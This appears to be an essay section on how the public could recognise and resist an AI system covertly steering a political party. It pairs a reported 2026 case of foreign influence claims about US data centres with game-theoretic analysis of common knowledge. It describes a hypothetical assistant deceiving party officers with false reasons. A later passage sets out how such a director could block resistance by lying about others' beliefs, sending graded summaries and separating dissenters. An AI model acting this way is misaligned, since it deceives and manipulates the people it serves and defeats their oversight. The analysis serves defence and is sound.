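A closer parallel to the tenants' party is a 2026 dispute in the United States over data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. A hidden actor did interfere in the dispute, but many people also had their own reasons to oppose the centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed from 2 to 18 March opposed having one built locally, 48 percent strongly. In a follow-up question, half of the opponents mentioned the centres' use of resources such as water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills.

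OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese but asked for short English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. The comments blamed data centres for rising bills and appeared on X beside links to genuine news stories. The users also asked for cartoons about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which it pays power stations to be available. OpenAI thought the users probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", meaning no sign that the posts had spread much outside the operation's own accounts.

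On 27 August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted on American AI and energy policy. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* reports that the accounts had names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson and shared articles from real local newspapers.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, then looked for the posts by searching an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an unusual hashtag in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had probably suspended them before they could attract followers. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

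Linvill identified fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and his search would have missed posts without the hashtag. Still, the posts he found cannot have mattered much. Even if 1,000 people had seen each of the 90 posts and all of them had changed their minds, that would be 90,000 people, or about one in 3,000 American adults.

The two announcements may also describe a single operation. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, and DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, thinks that OpenAI and X exposed at least some of the same network. Treating them as two Chinese campaigns would count some of the evidence twice. DiResta also notes that X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing, or whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or a small part of a large spam business.

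Until 2022, Twitter often gave outside researchers the posts it had removed so that they could answer such questions. That October it released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the midterm elections. DiResta's team at Stanford and their colleagues found that 84 percent of the networks' 705,864 tweets had received no likes. Musk bought the company the next day, and the practice soon ended. X could resume it, or a law could require it to, so this obstacle to checking an accusation need not be permanent.

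### From some accounts to the whole movement

Several people had already claimed far more than OpenAI and X found. In May, Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that foreign money was behind some of it. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the main investor in Stratos, a planned data centre in Utah, said his staff had studied IP addresses and found "two cells" working for China there. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* identifies the two groups he accused as Alliance for a Better Utah, a small non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy.

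OpenAI's report lent such claims some credibility, although it did not endorse them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called it a boon for Republicans and convenient for technology companies whose building projects faced local resistance. Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), implied that an attempt to stir up opposition had succeeded. A headline about X's announcement, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, gave the same impression, although Walker (2026) wrote in the article that organic opposition was "very real".

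X said that the 200 accounts posted in a way that "could manipulate" a legitimate debate. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, left out the "could". Townhall's *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda* (2026) conceded that nobody could know precisely how effective the accounts had been, but in the next sentence called the campaign "clearly working" because nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed local data centres. That opposition doesn't show that the campaign worked, since the same reasoning would treat any project's unpopularity as proof of a foreign plot against it.

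By October, House Speaker Mike Johnson was calling opposition to data centers a "Chinese psyop", or psychological operation. "It's not a conspiracy theory," he added, according to Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”*.

Some accusers were more careful. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, documented Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media that spread criticism of data centres, and the New York Times based an article on its work in July. Richards (2026) found nothing factually wrong with it in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*. But most of what the accounts and media spread was true, and much of it repeated American journalism, including reports by PBS and the New York Times itself. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Yet it had also warned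 that unchecked foreign activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition", and readers could easily mistake that warning for a finding.

Industry groups had the same difficulty and told Axios that they could not say precisely how many posts came from China and its proxies. One of their better examples was "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that posts from Bangladesh against data centres, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. The page deceives a real audience about where it comes from, but its location does not show who runs it or whether they want anything more than advertising income.

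### The strongest case for Chinese influence

Better evidence of outside influence came from Landover, Maryland, where plans for a $5 billion data centre stalled. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who lived nearby, started a petition against it in June 2025. According to RedState's *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026), the petition had 180 signatures before the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party, promoted it in a video, and later passed 20,000. McCollum agreed that the video had helped. The party shares funding and staff with groups in the network of Neville Roy Singham, an American millionaire in China who sympathises with the Chinese government. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank whose reports on foreign influence several Republicans cited, counted 21 local campaigns involving the party in 14 states.

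The timing is much more suggestive than anything about the 200 accounts. But China directed the campaign only if Beijing guided Singham on this issue, Singham guided the party, and the party guided McCollum, who says she took no money from groups connected to China. She had started the petition three months before the video. The party openly took part, putting its logo on protesters' signs. Popular Information adds that the party does not disclose its donors, so nobody outside it knows whether Singham is one. More than 500 American jurisdictions have restricted data centres, and the institute's report placed the party in only 11 of them. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, called much of the opposition "indisputably authentic".

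*China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made a stronger argument by claiming less. It pointed out that Chinese accounts had posed as Texans in 2022 to oppose a rare-earth processing plant, and it proposed sanctions on the contractors who run such operations. Readers can accept both the evidence and the proposal without believing that the operations worked.

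### How the opponents answered

Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, rejected the larger claim on the day the company's report appeared. He told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that a Chinese operation had tried to interfere in it without any sign of success. The order of events supports him. The Next Web (2026) reports that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion, while the posts Linvill found date from January 2026.

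Opposition to local data centres did then grow, from 49 percent in a survey ending in March to 61 percent in June and July, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by Heatmap, a climate news site, that moved from an even split in August 2025 to 71 percent opposed in May. One would expect such a rise if foreign propaganda were working, but also if more people were learning of plans to build a data centre near them. The level of opposition is also uncertain. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) mentions a Harvard and MIT poll in which only 32 percent were opposed and 40 percent were in favour. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap, and a writer who wants to show that a campaign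 succeeded can choose the poll that best supports that claim.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that fuelling the discontent would take China immense resources and coordination (University of Michigan's Ford School, *Green: “Antagonism toward data centers is real and organic”*). That is a good reason to doubt that China created the whole movement, but not to doubt that it interfered, because a few people with ChatGPT accounts can do that. Linvill made a better point when he told NPR that he could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but that China had no need to make them because the critics were real people with real opinions.

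An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the claim that China was secretly funding farmers and suburban mothers "outlandish and unsubstantiated", and grouped it with "anti-left conspiracy theories". Three days later OpenAI published its evidence of a real but tiny Chinese operation. The columnist was probably right about funding, which was a different claim. But readers who remembered only the "conspiracy theories" label might have dismissed OpenAI's finding too. Others might have remembered only the finding and thought it vindicated O'Leary.

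O'Leary had called his accusation "irrefutable fact", but in June he said that he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding, and Fox News, which had broadcast his claims, apologised. According to a member of Alliance for a Better Utah, he had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found that the organisation's revenue in 2024 was around $200,000, about the same as in every year of the past decade. The 2024 accounts gave no sign of such a payment, though they cannot rule out one in 2026. KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026) reports that two of the people he had accused sued him and the network in July. They say he corrected himself only after their lawyers demanded it. One of them, Gabrielle Finlayson, said that he had damaged a reputation she had spent years building. *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence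 claims* (Banta, 2026) reports that his lawyers later argued that no "reasonable viewer" had taken his claims as fact. But The Salt Lake Tribune had reported in June that a Utah senator apologised for sharing the claim, saying "I was duped".

False charges of this kind also hurt bystanders. The Chinese accounts had shared an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, and the Chronicle's owner had to tell the Washington Free Beacon that he had no relationship with them (*Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*). A tenant whose post the assistant happened to recommend could be in the same position.

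### Making a charge that can survive

The investigator of the tenants' party has better evidence than O'Leary had, but could still make the same mistake. The records show that an assistant added a line to its memory and then gave four officers false reasons for leaving the housing coalition, but not that it created the tenants' anger about rents. If the investigator announces that an AI system is behind the tenants' movement, thousands of members will know from their own experience that this is false, and may reject the rest of the finding too.

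The announcement should therefore name the decisions, as the charge sheet does, and say which ones the investigator is not attributing to the assistant. It might read like this:

> The assistant proposed that the party leave the housing coalition and make opposition to AI licensing its main demand, and it gave four officers false reasons for doing so. We have found no sign that it recruited members or started the campaign for rent control, which began before the party used the assistant. We will withdraw the charge if the edit history shows that a person wrote the line about licensing, or if minutes show that the committee made these decisions before receiving the advice.

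In the last sentence, the investigator commits in advance to what would count as failure, and the secretary can defend herself by publishing the minutes if she has them. If she has none and talks only about conspiracy theories, undecided members may notice that she was offered a simple way to win and did not take it.

Members also need to be able to accept the finding without calling themselves fools. In *The AI industry’s biggest mistake is treating voters like idiots*, a column on a conservative site, Meyrat (2026) thought the Marxist party's role in Landover deserved scrutiny, but warned that dismissing opponents of data centres as "dupes of China" would deepen the backlash. He had no experiment to support this, but people plausibly defend a movement harder when an accusation insults them. The investigator can truthfully say that high rents are a good reason to join a tenants' party, and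 that the members had a right to know who was advising their officers. Some members may still oppose AI licensing for their own reasons after reading the logs, and the investigator should not treat that as further proof of the assistant's influence.

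## From widespread belief to common knowledge

Suppose that within a few months, the investigator's announcement persuades 70 percent of the public that an AI assistant turned the tenants' party against AI licensing. The party may still carry on as before, because people who can resist only as a group have to guess what the others believe and whether they will act. The delegates who each received a private letter had the same problem.

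### Knowing what others know

Suppose the assistant has deceived two of the party's four officers, the treasurer and the branch chair. Officers can spot its false reasons in a colleague's memos but not in their own. All four therefore know that it has deceived an officer. But the treasurer does not know that the branch chair knows this. She thinks her own memos may be sound, and if they are, the branch chair has seen no false reasons.

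An examiner now tells all four together that the assistant has deceived at least one of them, and asks at each weekly meeting whether anyone knows they are a victim. At the first meeting nobody does. The treasurer then reasons that if her own memos were sound, the branch chair would have seen no other victim and would have known at once that he was one. He said nothing, so she must be a victim too. He reasons the same way about her, and both come forward at the second meeting. The examiner told them only what each already knew, but they could not have worked this out without the announcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an older version of this puzzle, about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces.

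The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). In his account, it normally rests on a public event. Everyone notices the event, can tell from it that the others have noticed it too, and draws the same conclusion. The endless chain of "she knows that he knows" then follows by logic, and nobody has to think it through.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically, using a list of situations. The list starts with the true situation and every situation that somebody considers possible. It then adds every situation that somebody would consider possible in one of those, and so on. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation on the list. Before the examiner spoke, the fact that there was at least one victim failed this test at the second step. The treasurer thought the branch chair might be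 the only victim, and in that case the chair would have thought it possible that there were no victims. The examiner's announcement removed that last situation from the list.

Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what a group shares in this way need not be true. If the examiner had been wrong and all four had trusted the announcement, they would have coordinated just as well. A false charge against the tenants' party could therefore unite people as effectively as a true one.

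### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that people who lack common knowledge can fail to get close enough to it by confirming things to one another, however many confirmations they exchange.

Suppose two delegates, Ana and Ben, are deciding whether to denounce the assistant at the party congress. If the evidence is genuine and both speak, each gains 1. A delegate who speaks alone loses 2, and so does anyone who speaks when the evidence is false. A delegate who stays silent neither gains nor loses. So to risk speaking, each needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will speak. The evidence has a 49 percent chance of being genuine, and only Ana finds out whether it is. If it is, her computer sends Ben a message. Their computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, but each message has a 5 percent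 chance of getting lost.

If the evidence is false, Ana stays silent. If Ben receives no message, the evidence is probably false, so he stays silent too. If Ana's computer sends the message but receives no confirmation, either the message got lost (a 5 percent chance) or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost (95 percent × 5 percent, or a 4.75 percent chance). The first case is slightly more likely, and in that case Ben stays silent. Ana is therefore less than half sure that he will speak, so she stays silent.

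Ben may have received the message and sent a confirmation, but heard nothing since. By the same arithmetic, his confirmation probably got lost. Ana would then be in the position just described and stay silent, so Ben stays silent too. The argument repeats at every later step. Even after a thousand messages, one delegate will still be waiting for a reply, and both will stay silent, as they would have with no messages.

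As Rubinstein observed, this result clashes with how we would expect people to behave. Two delegates who had exchanged seventeen confirmations would surely both speak. The result depends on each of them following the whole chain of reasoning and being certain that the other will too.

Ana and Ben do better if their computers send no confirmations. Ana then knows there is a 95 percent chance that Ben received the message. If she expects him to speak whenever he receives it, speaking earns her 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2, or 0.85 on average. If Ben has received it, he knows that she has the evidence and will speak. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they too can coordinate if messages seldom get lost. If an examiner had written to both delegates, neither would have had to wonder whether the other was still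 waiting for a reply.

According to *Faulty Communication*, the result can also hold for more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. If the tenants' party discusses the finding at forty separate branch meetings, each branch may still be unsure what the others concluded. The investigator should therefore favor announcing the finding once to the whole congress over holding a series of local briefings, even if the briefings would persuade more people.

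### How sure people need to be

Strict common knowledge may never occur among real people. The philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines two people looking at a toy boat whose mast is 300 centimetres tall. Each must allow that it may look a centimetre shorter to the other, who must allow for the same error in turn. After 200 such steps, the chain reaches 100 centimetres, so the two people lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than that. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replies that the chain often breaks because people know that some of the heights in between are impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

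A weaker standard than common knowledge is enough for most purposes. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a probability, *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely to be true, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. When *p* is close enough to 1, people behave much as they would under common knowledge, according to *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997). How high *p* must be depends on what people stand to lose.

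People who join a protest against the assistant's role in the tenants' party might each gain 1 if at least half of the public joins and lose 2 if fewer do, while those who stay at home gain and lose nothing. Someone who thinks that at least half will join with probability *p* can expect to gain *p* − 2(1 − *p*) from joining, which is positive only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

Now suppose that 70 percent of the public believes the finding, but each person thinks that only 40 percent of the others do. A person with this estimate would expect the protest to fall short of half even if every believer joined. Someone who treated the 40 percent as a rough guess, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would give the protest about a 16 percent chance of success and expect to lose about 1.5 by joining. So nobody joins, although the protest would have succeeded if every believer had. The absence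 of a protest then seems to confirm that few people believe the finding.

A broadcast could correct the mistake by announcing the true figure, if enough believers see it and know how many others are watching. The table shows how many people would join if every believer who saw a broadcast joined.

| Broadcast | Share of the public that would join | Can a believer safely join? |
|---|---|---|
| One that reaches 90 percent of believers | 63% | Yes, if the others join |
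| One that reaches 60 percent of believers | 42% | No |
| Two that each reach a different half, whose viewers know only of their own | 35% from each half | No |

A single broadcast has to reach at least 71 percent of believers, because believers are 70 percent of the public and 71 percent of them is about half of the public. Reaching them still does not guarantee a protest, because staying at home remains the sensible choice if everyone expects the others to do so. The organisers have to publicise the plan, including when and where to gather, as widely as the finding.

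In this example, the charge cannot become common *p*-belief among the whole public, because 30 percent reject it. But it can become common *p*-belief that 70 percent believe the charge. The general secretary could call the logs forgeries and still accept an honest poll showing that most people disagree with her. The investigator therefore does not have to convert the party's most loyal members to make a protest possible.

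### Evidence that public channels matter

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that ceremonies, and broadcasts such as the Super Bowl, partly serve to create common knowledge. People watching a coronation learn that the crowd is watching too. Chwe also found that companies advertising on American television tended to choose the most popular programmes, and pay more per viewer, when selling products that people prefer if others buy them too, such as a new kind of computer. This fits the idea that they were paying for viewers to know about one another, though advertisers may also value a big audience for other reasons.

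Experiments can separate the explanations better. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Kyle Thomas and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would receive only if the partner also chose to work together. Some participants learned of the opportunity privately. Others received some information from a messenger about what their partner knew, or heard a loudspeaker announce the opportunity to both. People tried to work together most often after the loudspeaker announcement, more often even than those who had learned from a messenger that their partner knew. The participants risked only a small sum of money, much less than the career a delegate might risk.

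*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias 2019) reports a field experiment in a small community in Mexico with a radio soap opera that condemned violence against women. Some residents heard it privately, while others heard it knowing that their neighbours were hearing it too. Arias found no evidence that private listening changed attitudes. Public listening made residents more likely to reject the violence and to think that their community rejected it. It also made them more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline.

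A public finding about the tenants' party could cause the same pessimism, persuading members that everyone now knows about the assistant but also that the problem is too big for them to solve. Arias measured attitudes in one community where nobody was trying to obstruct the broadcast, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave if the party's own communications worked against them.

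### Why the charge may not become public in this sense

People know that others get their news from different sources. Viewers of a channel that reports the finding cannot assume that a rival channel's viewers have heard it, or that the rival didn't present it as a smear. Each audience may then reason like the separate halves in the table. A joint broadcast would help, as would a party congress that everyone attends, but the channels' editors may not want to share a platform.

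Some members will also have reasons to deny the charge after they have heard it. Aumann proved that two people must hold the same opinion if they start from the same probabilities and their current opinions are common knowledge between them. Suppose the investigator is 90 percent sure of the charge and the general secretary is 10 percent sure. If they had started from the same view and trusted each other's reasoning, learning of the disagreement would make both keep revising their opinions until they agreed. In practice they could argue for years, like Democrats and Republicans over Russian interference in 2016. Aumann reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. A branch organiser who has given the party ten years of her life has a strong reason to disregard evidence for the charge.

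Other members may believe the charge but hide it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one thinks because of social pressure. This could explain the mistaken guess in the protest example. If 70 percent of people believe the finding but three in seven of those believers keep quiet, only 40 percent will admit to believing it. Anyone who judges public opinion by what people say will then guess too low, even if they reason correctly. The liar's dividend can make this worse, because a delegate who knows the logs are genuine may still worry that others believe they are fake.

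Hidden beliefs can also surface very quickly. In an example adapted from Kuran, one of ten delegates will protest whatever the others do. Two will join once two others have, and the next six will join once three, four, five, six, seven and eight others have, respectively. The last will never join. At first, only one delegate protests. But if one of the two delegates waiting for two others decides that one is enough, a second delegate joins, which brings in a third, then a fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer who saw a single protester the week before could not have known how close the party was to revolt. A long silence after a sound finding therefore does not show that the finding has failed.

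An AI director might know more about the delegates' doubts than the observer does. If the delegates confide in their assistants, the system could find the one delegate whose change of mind would start the protest, and reassure that person. It could also tell each doubter that hardly anyone else believes the charge. A human leader can spread the same lie, but would have to do so in many private conversations without the delegates telling each other what they had heard.

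The system could do damage even without lying outright. Suppose it writes 100 versions of a summary of the investigator's report and gives each member one. Version 1 leaves out the finding, version 100 gives it in full, and each version in between is slightly clearer than the one before. Members plan to protest in pairs, and each still needs to be more than two-thirds sure that their partner will protest. Each member thinks their partner is equally likely to have the version just below or just above their own.

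Readers of version 1 do nothing, because they have not learned of the finding. A reader of version 2 knows of it but sees a 50 percent chance that their partner has version 1, so they stay at home. A reader of version 3 then has the same doubt about readers of version 2, and so on up to version 100, whose reader knows everything. Kajii and Morris describe a similar case in which two people each observe a number. If they always observe the same number, many facts about the numbers become common *p*-belief whenever they are true, but if the numbers can differ even very slightly, those facts never become common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half.

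This only works if members suspect that the summaries differ. If they wrongly assume that everyone has the same text, some will turn up to protest and find themselves alone, which may discourage them the next time. Either way, the remedy is for everyone to receive the same text and see the others receiving it. Reading the finding aloud in a hall achieves this, but posting it in a party app that the assistant runs does not. The obstacle therefore lasts only if a movement has no channel left outside the system's control. A party's rules could guarantee such a channel by requiring an annual congress in person.

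### Acting without common knowledge

Many of those who could stop an AI director do not need the public to act with them, so they could resist it even if the charge never becomes common knowledge. Pessimists who expect that outcome usually assume that resistance would then be impossible. An AI company can close the general secretary's account based on its own logs. A platform can remove accounts that pose as tenants, as X seems to have done with the Chinese accounts posting about data centres before they found an audience. An election authority can investigate undeclared help to a campaign, and a court can order the party to preserve its records. Judges who hear a case together also have something very close to common knowledge of the evidence among themselves, because they have all sat through it in the same room.

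A member can also resign, stop paying dues or switch off the assistant without coordinating with anyone. A secret ballot is especially useful because someone who votes to remove the assistant loses nothing if few others do. In the protest example, people needed to be two-thirds sure of success only because a failed protest would leave them 2 worse off. If they lose nothing by failing, every believer can vote for removal, and 70 percent of the votes will be enough. Once the party announces the count, everyone also learns how many others believed the charge, including those who had hidden their view. A ballot won't work if the leadership can refuse to hold it or if the assistant counts the votes.

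A minority may also be able to act once its members know about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Chwe in which people join a revolt only if enough others do. They know how willing their friends are to revolt, but not strangers. Suppose four branch chairs will each revolt only if at least three of the four do. If they are arranged in a square and each talks only to the two neighbours, nobody revolts, because each knows that both neighbours are willing but not whether either neighbour knows of enough willing people to risk it.

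If three of them all talk to one another, and the fourth talks to only one of the three, those three revolt. Each knows that all three are willing, knows that the others know it, and so on, so they have common knowledge among themselves without a public announcement. They don't need the fourth. Both arrangements contain four friendships, so the different outcome comes from who knows whom. In larger networks, such a group can prompt others to act that were waiting for a first move. Five dissenting chairs who trust one another might therefore bring in a branch that would never have moved first.

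The same model shows how a director could prevent this. Replacing one friendship in the triangle with a tie to the fourth chair restores the square. An assistant that schedules the party's meetings might separate two chairs without either noticing. Close friends form groups like the triangle more easily, but they tend to know the same people, so news of their plans travels slowly. If each chair would act only with twenty others, a small circle of friends would not be enough, and the dissenters would need wider, looser ties, which take longer to produce common knowledge.

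A more general objection is that coordination may not need common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, say that perfect coordination requires it, but a protest can succeed with imperfect coordination. Lederman goes further and argues that the electronic mail game is misleading because it treats the players' rationality as common knowledge. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Ben is hot-headed and will speak as soon as he has the evidence, whatever the risk. After a single confirmation, she knows he has it, and she speaks because 75 percent is more than the two-thirds chance she needs. Real delegates probably resemble Ana and Ben in this version more than in Rubinstein's. A reputation for speaking out may therefore help more than another round of confirmations, although a movement that punishes dissent will have driven out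 many people with that reputation.

The institutions can fail too. An AI company may be unwilling to close the account, or unable to if the model is open-weight. A platform can remove false tenants but has no reason to remove the real ones who repeat what the assistant told their leaders. If officials act on a finding without publishing the evidence, they may stop the assistant but leave members convinced that the state has attacked their party. Those members might then set up a new party with another assistant. A mistaken official can also do a lot of harm before anyone outside the office has checked the evidence.

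These replies are weakest when officials belong to the movement. Suppose the tenants' party has entered government and appointed three of the five election commissioners. The other two may be certain, on excellent evidence, that an AI system directs the party, but they will lose the vote. A court might still order the commission to act, but the order depends on police officers and civil servants, each of whom has to expect that colleagues will obey it. They are in the same position as the delegates, and so are the citizens who might pressure them from outside. The penalty for failure will probably have risen too. If protesting without enough support now brings a loss of 9 instead of 2, because the government can dismiss or prosecute those who try, people need to be 90 percent sure of success before they join.
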